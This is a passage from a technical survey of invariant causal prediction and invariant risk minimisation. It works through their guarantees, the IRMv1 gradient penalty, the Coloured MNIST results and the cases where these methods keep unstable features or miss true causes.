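With the original environments, ICP returns nothing, as it should, because models A and B fit the data equally well. It returns shape only when shape is a cause and an environment has changed how often each shape occurs. In the last row, the intervention is on the label itself, which violates the method's main assumption, but ICP still does not return a false cause. Bühlmann explains that this is the usual result when environments act directly on the label, unless separate effects happen to cancel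 exactly. If there is no such cancellation, the returned features are causes of the label with probability at least 1 − α even when there are unobserved common causes, though some may be indirect.

The guarantee limits false inclusions but not omissions, and ICP often omits true causes. It returns no features if the label's distribution is the same in every environment, because the empty set then passes the test. It also returns no features if two subsets with no feature in common both pass. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, a separate intervention on every feature is enough to ensure that ICP finds all the direct causes, though fewer often suffice. Interventions on effects of the label can only rule those effects out as causes.

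Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods in 100 simulated settings. ICP kept its rate of false inclusions at or below the intended 5%, whereas every other method reached 40% or more in some settings. ICP found exactly the right set most often in 23 settings, and LiNGAM, which requires non-normal noise, did so in 54. In the yeast data on 6,170 genes, ICP found only eight significant effects, but Bühlmann reports that deletion experiments confirmed six of them.

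ICP also needs variables that could plausibly be causes. A gene's activity could be a cause, but a single pixel could not, because the same pixel may show a cow in one photograph and grass in the next. No subset of pixels corresponds to "shape". In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) proved that invariance alone cannot recover the underlying variables from images. If we scramble the true variables with any reversible function and build the reverse into the final predictor, every prediction stays the same.

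The number of subsets doubles with each additional feature. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, 30 have more than a billion, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have about 10²³⁶. ICP can stop early if the empty set passes, and researchers can first shorten the list of features with ordinary regression. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues kept ten candidates for each gene and tested subsets of at most three, which leaves 176 subsets.

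No fast algorithm for finding invariant features is likely to work in every case. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments, even for linear models with exactly known covariances. An algorithm that could always decide this in time polynomial in the number of features would show that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

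### The three-variable regression

ICP can fail in the three-variable model that Arjovsky and colleagues use. In that model, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. The noise in X1 and in Y has variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. As estimates of Y, X1 has error variance σ² and X2 has error variance 1. Least squares weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance, so X2 gets nearly all the weight.

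| Features used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Residual variance, σ² = 10 | Residual variance, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, which is the correct causal relation. But the residual of this regression is the noise in Y, whose variance rises from 10 to 20 between the environments. A test for equal residual distributions therefore rejects X1, even though it is the only direct cause of Y.

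The same test may accept the wrong features. For X2 alone, and for X1 and X2 together, the residual variances differ by at most 5% between environments. With 1,000 examples per environment, the ratio of two estimated variances has a standard error of about 6%, so the test would usually miss the difference. ICP would then reject the empty set and X1 alone, accept X2 alone and usually the pair, and return X2 as the only direct cause, even though X2 is an effect of Y. The guarantee does not apply here because it assumes the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment. With far more data, ICP would reject all four subsets and return nothing.

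Bühlmann suggests comparing only the coefficients in such cases. With enough data, this rejects X2 and the pair and accepts X1. But it also accepts the empty set, because a regression without features predicts the same average, 0, in both environments, so the accepted subsets again have no features in common. To obtain X1, we have to choose the accepted subset that predicts best, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues do, which gives up ICP's protection against false inclusions. Gu and colleagues explain that ICP tends to select too few of the direct causes, while methods that select the largest or most predictive stable set can also include effects of the label that no environment has changed.

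### The lowest worst-case risk

Predicting from X1 alone seems a poor choice in the training environments. Its mean squared error is 10 in one and 20 in the other, compared with 0.91 and 0.95 for the best predictors that use both features. Its advantage appears only under stronger interventions. Suppose someone sets X1 to a and X2 to b. Then Y = a + noise, and the predictor w1·X1 + w2·X2 has an expected squared error of

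((1 − w1)·a − w2·b)² + σ².

This error is σ² for every a and b if w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. For any other weights, we can make it as large as we like by choosing a and b.

Bing and colleagues prove a general version for nonlinear functions. Let Y = f(direct causes) + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero, and suppose an intervention sets all the features to a list of values a. The features then contain no information about ε, so a predictor g has the expected squared error

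(f(a) − g(a))² + Var(ε).

For g = f, this is Var(ε) whatever the intervention. Any other predictor differs from f for some a, and setting the features to those values gives it a larger error. The causal function f therefore has the lowest worst-case risk, and no other predictor equals it. The result rests on several assumptions:

- The interventions can set every feature to any value. If shifts are limited, a predictor that also uses non-causal features may have a lower worst-case risk.
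- The label's equation stays the same. The variance of its noise must also stay the same or at least have the same upper limit whatever values the features take.
- The noise is added to f, and the loss is the squared error.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to models with unobserved common causes. If at least one of the possible interventions makes the features independent of those causes, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than f. This is because no predictor has a lower risk than f under that intervention, and the risk of f is the same under all the others. Other predictors may have the same worst-case risk as f.

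They also distinguish whether f is optimal from whether it can be learned. An intervention may move the features outside the range of the training data, where many functions that fit the data equally well give different predictions. Learning f there requires an assumption about its form, for example that it continues in a straight line. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, which can fit almost any function.

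The two-bit example shows how much the result depends on the causal direction. If someone can set both shape and colour, the best predictor under model A is the shape predictor, 0.5 · X1, with a loss of 0.375. Under model B, the features contain no information about the label after such an intervention, so the best predictor always outputs 0, with a loss of 0.5. The shape predictor's loss rises to 0.625. Both models produce the same training data, so the data cannot determine which predictor has the lowest worst-case risk under arbitrary interventions.

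If only the relation between colour and label can change, the shape predictor has the lowest worst-case risk under both models. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for any set of features, causal or not, across all environments in which the label's distribution given those features stays the same. In some of these environments the remaining features are pure noise, so no predictor can do better there than the best one that uses only the stable features. When some subsets of the stable features might work better than others, *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) selects the subset with the lowest worst-case risk. It proves that each subset's worst case occurs when the changing features become exact functions of their causes.

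A classifier is protected when the relation it relies on still holds at test time. Direct causes have an advantage because their joint relation to the label stays the same under any intervention that doesn't change the equation that determines the label, whereas intervening on one of the label's effects breaks that effect's relation to the label.

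## Invariant risk minimisation: the objective and the algorithm

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) requires named variables that could be causes, and single pixels do not qualify. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method for images that constructs its own variables and then compares them across environments. They also wanted to avoid ICP's search over every subset of features and its test for equal residuals, which rejects the true cause in the three-variable model.

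In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a neural network learns the variables by gradient descent. Unlike ICP, IRM does not bound the probability of including a non-causal feature.

### Invariant predictors

Split a network into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a final classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The whole predictor is w∘Φ, and Rₑ(w∘Φ) is its risk in environment e. Φ yields an invariant predictor if a single w satisfies

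Rₑ(w∘Φ) ≤ Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) for every classifier w̄ and every environment e.

In other words, a hospital that kept Φ and retrained only the final classifier on its own patients would gain nothing.

For the square loss, the best prediction for inputs with Φ(X) = h is their average label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, it is the probability of each label, which is also an average. The definition is therefore equivalent to requiring that

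E[Y | Φ(X) = h]

be the same in every environment where the value h occurs. Only the average has to match, so the noise in the label may vary, as it does in the three-variable model.

The condition does not apply to values of h that occur in only one environment. If Φ preserved the traces of each hospital's scanner, no two hospitals would share a value of h, and a classifier that applied a separate rule to each hospital would count as invariant.

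The table applies the condition to the two-bit example. It gives the average label when the features that Φ keeps are equal to 1.

| Φ keeps | Colour disagrees 10% of the time | Colour disagrees 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Colour | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Shape and colour | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Kamath and colleagues proved that the only invariant predictors here are the constant 0 and the shape predictor, 0.5 · X1. Any two environments with different colour rates are enough to exclude all the others.

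### The two-level problem

Since a constant can be invariant, IRM also asks for a low error:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,  
subject to w minimising Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄ in every training environment e.

In the two-bit example, only the constant 0, with a loss of 0.5, and the shape predictor, with a loss of 0.375, satisfy the constraint, so IRM chooses the shape predictor. The ERM predictor has a lower loss, 0.218, but violates the constraint.

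Each constraint is itself an optimisation problem. To check one representation Φ, we would have to train a separate final classifier in every environment, and again after each change to Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived IRMv1, an approximation that we can optimise with ordinary gradient descent.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

They began by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

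Σₑ [Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)].

Here D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment. The three-variable model shows why this fails. Let Φ(X) = (X1, c·X2) and w = (1, 0). The prediction is X1 whatever the value of c, but the representation discards X2 only when c = 0. The best classifier for the environment has the weights 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/((σ² + 1)c), so the squared distance is

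(σ²/(σ² + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²).

As c approaches 0, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger second weight, and the distance grows without limit. At exactly c = 0, the second weight has no effect, and the distance drops to 0. Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore push c away from 0, the correct value.

The alternative is to measure how badly w violates the equations that define the optimum. With the square loss, the best linear classifier satisfies E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so the penalty can be

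D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the example this equals c²σ⁴, which falls smoothly to 0. The table compares the two penalties for σ² = 10.

| c | Distance between classifiers | Violation of the equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training could still make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the predictor any more invariant. For example, if we divide Φ by 100 and multiply w by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. Fixing w prevents this rescaling. In principle, it doesn't restrict which predictors the model can represent, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to the features that w would otherwise have to undo.

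For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that w can simply be the number 1. Φ then outputs a single number, the prediction itself. Their theorem states that a predictor with weights v is invariant for some linear representation if and only if

v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment.

This means that, to first order, multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not lower the loss in any training environment. When this condition holds, the gradient of the loss in each environment is perpendicular to v, so we can construct a representation that keeps v and discards all the directions in which the loss could still fall.

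Finally, E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY] is the gradient of the square loss (with its factor of ½) with respect to w. Using the gradient directly extends the penalty to other convex losses, such as cross-entropy. The result is IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ.

With λ = 0, the objective is ERM. In a network that outputs log-odds, w scales the network's confidence. The penalty is zero when making the network slightly more or less confident on every input would not lower the loss in any environment.

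Testing only whether a rescaling would help is weaker than testing every possible final classifier. For example, a network that always outputs 0 has no penalty, even if the average label differs between environments. Arjovsky et al. expected the loss term to eliminate such predictors but left open whether it would eliminate all others. Kamath et al. and Rosenfeld et al. later found non-invariant predictors with a low training loss and a penalty at or near zero.

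### The penalty in the two-bit example

With the loss ½(f − Y)², the gradient in the penalty is E[f²] − E[fY]. For a predictor a·X1, which uses only shape, it is

a² − 0.5a = a(a − 0.5)

in both environments, because the average of X1·Y is 0.5 in each. At a = 0.5 it is zero in both.

For a predictor b·X2, which uses only colour, the gradient is b(b − 0.8) in the first environment, where colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and b(b − 0.6) in the second, where it disagrees 20% of the time. Both gradients are zero only when b = 0. At b = 0.7, the best value for the pooled data, they are −0.07 and 0.07, so increasing b would lower the first environment's loss and raise the second's. These gradients cancel when the data are pooled, so ERM leaves b at 0.7. IRMv1 squares the gradients before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.0098.

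The gradients of the ERM predictor, which uses both features, are −0.042 and 0.042, so its penalty is only 0.0036. The shape predictor's total loss over the two environments is 0.314 higher than the ERM predictor's, so its IRMv1 objective is lower only if λ exceeds about 87. Even then, a predictor between the two has a lower objective than either. The table shows the best predictor for several values of λ.

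| λ | Output, shape 1 and colour 1 | Output, shape 1 and colour −1 | Average training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.89 | −0.31 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.253 | 0.646 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.330 | 0.438 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.370 | 0.381 |
| Shape predictor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

At λ = 100, the sign of the output already follows the shape, but its magnitude still depends heavily on colour. Because the penalty is the square of a small number, λ must be in the thousands to remove nearly all the influence of colour.

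A larger penalty weight λ isn't always better on real data. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film descriptions as an unstable feature. When they raised λ from 10 to 100, a measure of the classifier's reliance on the names fell from 0.146 to 0.049, but its accuracy on shifted data also fell, from 74.5% to 70.4%. Kamath and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody knew a principled way to choose λ.

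The penalty can also have a local minimum that traps gradient descent. For the colour predictor b·X2, the penalty is 0 at b = 0, rises to 0.033 near b = 0.36, and falls to 0.0096 near b = 0.69. Gradient descent on the penalty alone, starting from b = 0.7, would stop at this local minimum and never reach zero. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analysed the same penalty for a single feature whose weight is the product of two trained parameters. They predicted that reliance on an unstable feature need not fall steadily as λ grows and may drop sharply when λ is large. In their simulations with small networks, reliance also rose and fell as λ increased.

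### The training loop

IRMv1 needs only a small change to an ordinary training program. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from every training environment, keeping the environments separate.
2. Run the network, multiply its outputs by a dummy number w = 1, and calculate the loss of each example.
3. Split each environment's batch at random into two halves. Differentiate the average loss of each half with respect to w, and multiply the two derivatives together.
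4. Add up the environments' average losses, plus λ times the products from step 3.
5. Differentiate this total with respect to the network's parameters and update them. Leave w at 1.

We use two halves because squaring the derivative from a single batch would let its random error bias the penalty upwards. In the two-bit example, the shape predictor's true penalty is zero. Its derivative for a single example is −0.25 when the shape matches the label and 0.75 when it does not, so the variance is 0.1875. In a batch of 100, the squared average would be 0.0019 on average, compared with a true penalty of 0.0049 per environment for the colour predictor at b = 0.7. Errors in two independent halves are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so the product of the two derivatives averages out to the true penalty. A single product can be negative, although the true penalty cannot.

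Arjovsky and colleagues' published example code gives the penalty 100,000 times the weight of the loss. *Fishr* (2021), which introduces a related method, lists the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues' main image experiment. The penalty weight was about 91,257 and applied in full only after 190 steps, so the network first learned to predict and then to be invariant. Each batch held all 25,000 images in one environment.

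### A guarantee for linear models

Equal optimal classifiers in the training environments do not guarantee equal optimal classifiers elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that they do under certain conditions in a linear model:

Y = γ·Z1 + ε  
X = S(Z1, Z2)

Z1 stands for the features with a stable relation to the label, and ε is zero-mean noise independent of Z1. Z2 stands for all other features, which may be correlated with Z1 and ε in any way, and these correlations may differ between environments. The learner receives only X, a fixed linear mixture of Z1 and Z2 from which some linear function can recover Z1.

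Suppose X has d dimensions and the linear representation Φ keeps r independent directions. The result, Theorem 9 in the paper, requires more than

d − r + d/r

training environments in "linear general position". If one final classifier is then optimal on Φ in all of them, the predictor is invariant in every environment the model allows.

General position is a requirement that the environments differ enough. Let δ be the difference between a predictor's weights and the correct ones. In each environment, the gradient of the loss at that predictor is

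E[XXᵀ]δ − E[Xε].

The environments are in general position if, for every non-zero δ, these gradients together span more than d − r dimensions.

The proof is by contradiction. If the final classifier is optimal on Φ, no change to it can lower the loss, so every environment's gradient must lie in the directions that Φ discards, which span only d − r dimensions. If the weights were wrong, the gradients would span more than d − r dimensions, so the weights must be correct.

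With ten dimensions, a representation that keeps one direction requires 20 environments, and one that keeps five requires eight. Φ has to discard every direction in which X is correlated with the noise, so the number kept can't be chosen freely. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the theorem requires 1,568 environments if Φ keeps a single direction.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and the three-variable model bears this out. With d = 2 and r = 1, the theorem asks for four environments. But the condition v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 works out as

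σ²(v1² + 2v1v2 + 2v2² − v1 − 2v2) + v2² = 0.

This can hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if v2 = 0 and v1 is 0 or 1. The only predictors that satisfy the condition in both training environments are therefore the constant 0 and the causal predictor X1, and X1 has the lower loss.

They also ran simulations with ten causal and ten non-causal features, some with scrambled inputs or an unobserved common cause. They used three training environments, although the theorem requires 13 for a representation with ten directions. In all eight versions, IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately overall than ERM or ICP, and in most its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP usually rejected most of the features, including true causes.

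The diversity of the environments matters more than their exact number. Environments with randomly chosen covariances are in general position with probability 1, but two random halves of one dataset are not, because they have the same distribution. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for a model in which environments differ only in how the label shifts the unstable features. If that shift is the same in every training environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

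The corresponding theorem for ICP, by Peters and colleagues, assumes normally distributed data and particular kinds of intervention. Theorem 9 does not require these assumptions or a causal graph, so it does not establish that Z1 causes Y. In normally distributed data, an effect of Y can also serve as Z1 if its relation to Y never changes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) finds that, even among measured variables, the direct causes are only the smallest of several invariant sets, and that identifying them requires two further conditions on the environments. IRM picks the invariant predictor with the lowest loss, so it can include stable effects of Y.

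Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations, which include those of deep networks. Theorem 9 does not even cover the two-bit example because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, flipping a sign at random is not the same as adding independent noise.

### Coloured MNIST

The main test of IRMv1 on images was Coloured MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from handwritten digits in three steps:

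1. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. They flipped this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. They coloured the image red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, then swapped the colour with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

The digit thus causes the label, and the label causes the colour, as in model A. The random flips in the second step limit any classifier that ignores colour to about 75% accuracy, while a classifier that uses only colour reaches 85% on the pooled training environments. The table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs.

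| Accuracy, % | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

The ERM network's training accuracy exceeds 85%, the most that shape and colour together allow on new images from the same mixture, so it must have memorised some of the flipped labels. IRMv1 removed most of the reliance on colour without anyone having to identify colour as the problem, whereas the greyscale network was trained on images from which someone had removed the colour. IRMv1's accuracy was still about four points lower at test than in training, a sign that some reliance on colour remained. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's output in each environment. The curves were closer together for IRMv1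 than for ERM but separated at extreme outputs, probably because few images produced such outputs.

The size of ERM's failure depends on the choice to reverse the colours at test. If the test environment had resembled the pooled training data, colour would have been the better feature.

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested the networks at 19 rates of disagreement, from 5% to 95%. IRMv1 averaged 67.1% accuracy, with a gap of only 3.4 points between its best and worst rates, while ERM averaged 49.2%, with a gap of 90.7 points. IRM-Game, a variant that trains a separate final classifier for each environment, beat IRMv1 at the usual 90% rate but did worse at rates below 40%. Training IRMv1 on batches of 1,024 images instead of full batches raised its average accuracy to 68.3% and reduced its gap to 2.0 points.

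The choice of settings also favoured IRMv1 in the original comparison. According to Kamath and colleagues, the IRMv1 settings came from a random search that selected the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) describes selection on data from the test environment as standard for this dataset, although such data would not be available in a real application.

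Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings and the square loss. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But when they picked the IRMv1 network with the best objective value on the training environments alone, its test loss was notably higher than that of always predicting 0.

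## When invariant risk minimisation keeps unstable features

Poorly chosen settings are only one reason IRM can fail. Even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, IRMv1 can prefer a predictor that relies on an unstable feature. Kamath and colleagues found such a case by changing three numbers in the two-bit example. In their version, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time instead of 25%. Colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test.

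### A penalty that detects only rescaling

The table compares three predictors on this version of the example.

| Predictor | Output, shape 1 and colour 1 | Output, shape 1 and colour −1 | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

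The full IRM objective selects the shape predictor, but IRMv1 selects a predictor that relies on colour even more than ERM's does. Changing the colour moves the IRMv1 predictor's output by 0.66, compared with 0.49 for ERM.

This predictor is f = 0.625 · X1 + 0.331 · X2. Its penalty in each environment is the square of E[f²] − E[fY]. Let b be the average of X2·Y, which is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.5 in the second. The average of X1·Y is 0.8 in both, and the average of X1·X2 is 0.8b, because the two features are independent given the label. Therefore

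E[f²] = 0.625² + 0.331² + 2 · 0.625 · 0.331 · 0.8b = 0.5 + 0.331b  
E[fY] = 0.625 · 0.8 + 0.331b = 0.5 + 0.331b.

Both averages are 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second, so the penalty is zero in each.

The predictor is still not invariant. When shape and colour are both 1, it outputs 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When shape is 1 and colour is −1, it outputs 0.294, but the averages are 0.385 and 0.500. The first output is too high and the second too low, so scaling both up would make the first error worse and the second better, and to first order the two effects on the loss cancel. A final classifier that could adjust the outputs separately would lower the loss, so the full IRM constraint excludes this predictor.

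Adding any number of environments of the same kind would not stop IRMv1 from selecting this predictor. The two averages are equal for every value of b, and the predictor has a lower loss than the shape predictor whenever colour disagrees with the label less than about 29% of the time.

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out when predictors like this exist. Write f = w1·X1 + w2·X2, and let a be the average of X1·Y. Subtracting one environment's zero-gradient condition from the other's leaves

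2a · w1 · w2 = w2.

Either w2 = 0, and the predictor ignores colour, or w1 = 1/(2a). In the second case, w2² = ½ − 1/(4a²), which is positive only if shape disagrees with the label less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. The failure therefore appears only when shape, the stable feature, predicts the label well. In the original two-bit example and in Coloured MNIST, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, so the failure does not occur. For the logistic loss, the lower cutoff is 7.7% instead of 14.6%.

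Its practical effect is limited in this example. All three predictors have the same sign as the shape, so as yes-or-no classifiers they are all correct 90% of the time at test and differ only in confidence. Kamath and colleagues also repeated their Coloured MNIST experiment with the new rates. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so IRMv1 lost its advantage but did not do worse, as the theory had predicted. The failure was clearest in a network that processed digit and colour separately, with colour instead of the digit as the stable feature.

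The natural remedy is a penalty that tests more than rescaling. Arjovsky and colleagues had already asked how to construct such a penalty for non-linear final classifiers, and Kamath and colleagues left the same problem open.

### Choosing between two stable features

The full IRM objective can also select a poor predictor. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1. Given either feature alone, the average label is 0.3 times that feature in every environment. The average label given both features varies between environments, so an invariant predictor can use either feature but not both.

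The first feature is non-zero two thirds of the time in every environment. The second is nearly always non-zero in some environments and nearly always 0 in others. If the second feature is non-zero more than two thirds of the time in the training environments, IRM selects it. In an environment where the second feature is nearly always 0, its loss rises to 0.5, no better than always predicting 0, while the first feature's loss is still 0.47.

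Here the second feature's relation to the label is stable, but its usefulness varies between environments. Requiring the joint distribution of prediction and label to be the same in every environment would exclude the feature. However, no useful predictor could meet that requirement if class proportions differed between environments.

### Fewer environments than unstable features

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a failure that a more flexible final classifier would not repair. In their model, the label Y is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise, and it generates two groups of features:

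stable features = Y · μ_c + noise with variance σ_c²  
unstable features = Y · μₑ + noise with variance σₑ²

The noise is normally distributed and independent across features. Both μ_c and μₑ are vectors with one entry per feature. The values of μ_c and σ_c² are the same in every environment, while μₑ and σₑ² depend on the environment. The training data is unlimited, but each input is a mixture of all the features, from which some function can recover them.

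In this model, the log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of the features, and the best weight for each is 2μ/σ². An unstable feature's best weight therefore usually changes between environments, but a combination of several unstable features can have the same best weight in every environment.

Suppose two unstable features each have noise variance 1. Their values of μₑ are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Their sum is 3Y plus noise with variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 2 · 3/2 = 3 in both. The probability of each label given the sum is also the same in both, so the sum satisfies the full IRM constraint. If the labels are balanced, a classifier that uses only the sum is right 98% of the time, while one that uses a single stable feature with μ_c = 1 and σ_c² = 1 is right 84% of the time. IRM's objective therefore favours keeping the sum.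 If both unstable correlations reverse at test time, the classifier that uses only the sum is right 2% of the time.

A third environment, in which both values are 2, would expose the problem. The sum would be 4Y plus the same noise, so its best weight would be 4. No other combination of the two features has the same non-zero weight in all three environments.

In general, a combination with weights p passes if

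p · μₑ = c · σₑ² in every environment e,

for some constant c that does not depend on the environment. This is one equation per environment, with one unknown per unstable feature. If there are at least as many unstable features as environments, and the lists μₑ are linearly independent, a solution with c ≠ 0 always exists. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that adding this combination to the stable features lowers the training loss, so the best solution to the IRM objective uses unstable features. If the environments outnumber the unstable features, then apart from degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint and gives a useful classifier discards all of them.

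The researchers checked the threshold in simulations with three stable and six unstable features. With up to six environments, IRM mostly performed like ERM, and both failed when the unstable correlations reversed. With seven or more environments, IRM did far better than ERM under reversal. But IRM training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

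Rosenfeld and colleagues require fewer environments than Theorem 9, the guarantee by Arjovsky and colleagues for linear models. For a representation that keeps three of nine dimensions, their result requires seven environments rather than the ten in Theorem 9, but it assumes a much more specific model. They also point out that Theorem 9 takes the number of dimensions kept as given, although the IRM objective does not control it.

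The limit is more serious for datasets with more unstable features. Coloured MNIST has one, so two environments can be enough. Nobody knows how many there are in photographs from a few hospitals or camera sites. Fewer environments may sometimes be enough. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites a method whose required number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of unstable features, provided that those features have a low-dimensional structure.

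The environments must also be representative. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuously changing family of two-bit environments in which only colour's relation to the label changes over the first quarter of the range, and only shape's changes over the rest. A learner trained on all of the infinitely many environments in the first quarter would wrongly conclude that shape is stable. Such an abrupt change is impossible if the probabilities are an analytic function of the environment. In that case, if inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. This result applies to the full IRM constraint, whereas their general proof for the weaker constraint behind IRMv1 needs a whole range of environments.

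### Invariant near the training data, ERM elsewhere

With linear representations, each new environment removes some of the remaining solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that this argument does not hold for non-linear representations by constructing a predictor that ignores unstable features on nearly all the training data but uses them elsewhere.

Take 100 unstable features with noise variance 1. For each class in each environment, the values of these features cluster around a centre, and a typical example lies at a distance of about √100 = 10 from it. Now draw a ball of radius √200 ≈ 14 around every centre. By their bound, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside all the balls. The predictor works as follows:

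- Inside any ball, the representation outputs only the stable features.
- Outside the balls, it outputs all the features.
- The final classifier always uses the weights that ERM would choose.

This predictor is identical to the best invariant one inside the balls and to ERM outside them. Its IRM penalty is at most proportional to the square of the fraction of examples outside the balls, here roughly 10⁻¹¹, times a factor that depends on the number of unstable features and the position of the centres. ERM tends to have a lower loss on those few examples, which can more than offset the penalty, so the predictor can have a lower IRMv1 objective than the invariant one.

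If a new environment's centres lie far from all the old ones, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97%.

The theorem proves that this predictor exists but does not show that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues built the representation by hand, knowing where the centres were and which features were stable. The best invariant predictor has zero penalty and makes the same predictions as their constructed predictor on nearly all the training data. Whichever of the two a trained network would resemble outside the balls depends on its architecture, initial weights and optimiser, which the theorem does not cover. A similar construction works against any method that evaluates a flexible function only on its training data. The result rules out a general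 guarantee for non-linear IRM but gives no estimate of how often trained networks will fail.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. They argue that ERM would do just as well if the training environments covered the space of possible environments, but this does not follow when the environments share the same inputs. In the original two-bit example, all four combinations of shape and colour occur in every environment, so the predictor cannot switch to another rule on unseen inputs. IRM selects the shape predictor, while ERM fails when the colour correlation reverses. Kamath and colleagues note that Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction relies on environments that barely overlap, and they cite work arguing that IRM can beat ERM only if the environments overlap substantially.

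### Overfitting the penalty

With a finite sample, even an invariant predictor will not look exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues simulated sampling error in a two-bit example with three training environments, where shape is wrong 25% of the time in each environment and colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. They changed the six rates slightly, for example from 25% to 24.5% and from 10% to 10.5%. Only the constant predictor 0 then met the zero-gradient condition exactly in all three environments. With a moderate λ, IRMv1 gave nearly the same predictor as it had before the change, but as λ grew, it abruptly switched to the constant 0. A larger λ is therefore safe only with a larger sample.

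A large network can satisfy the penalty by memorising its training data. If every prediction equals its label, the loss is zero and no rescaling can reduce it, so the penalty is also zero. In the original two-bit example, a network that memorised the data would have a lower training loss than the shape predictor, whose loss is 0.375.

Zhou and colleagues analysed a linear model with stable, unstable and purely random features. They proved that if there are more features than training examples, some predictor has an IRMv1 objective of zero, whatever the environments look like. If the unstable and random features alone outnumber the examples, a predictor can reach zero without using any stable feature. More diverse environments therefore do not help here, although they remedy most of the other failures.

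They then trained networks with three hidden layers on 50,000 Coloured MNIST images. The table gives test accuracy by the number of units in each layer. Sparse IRM, their own method, limits how many of the network's weights can be active during training.

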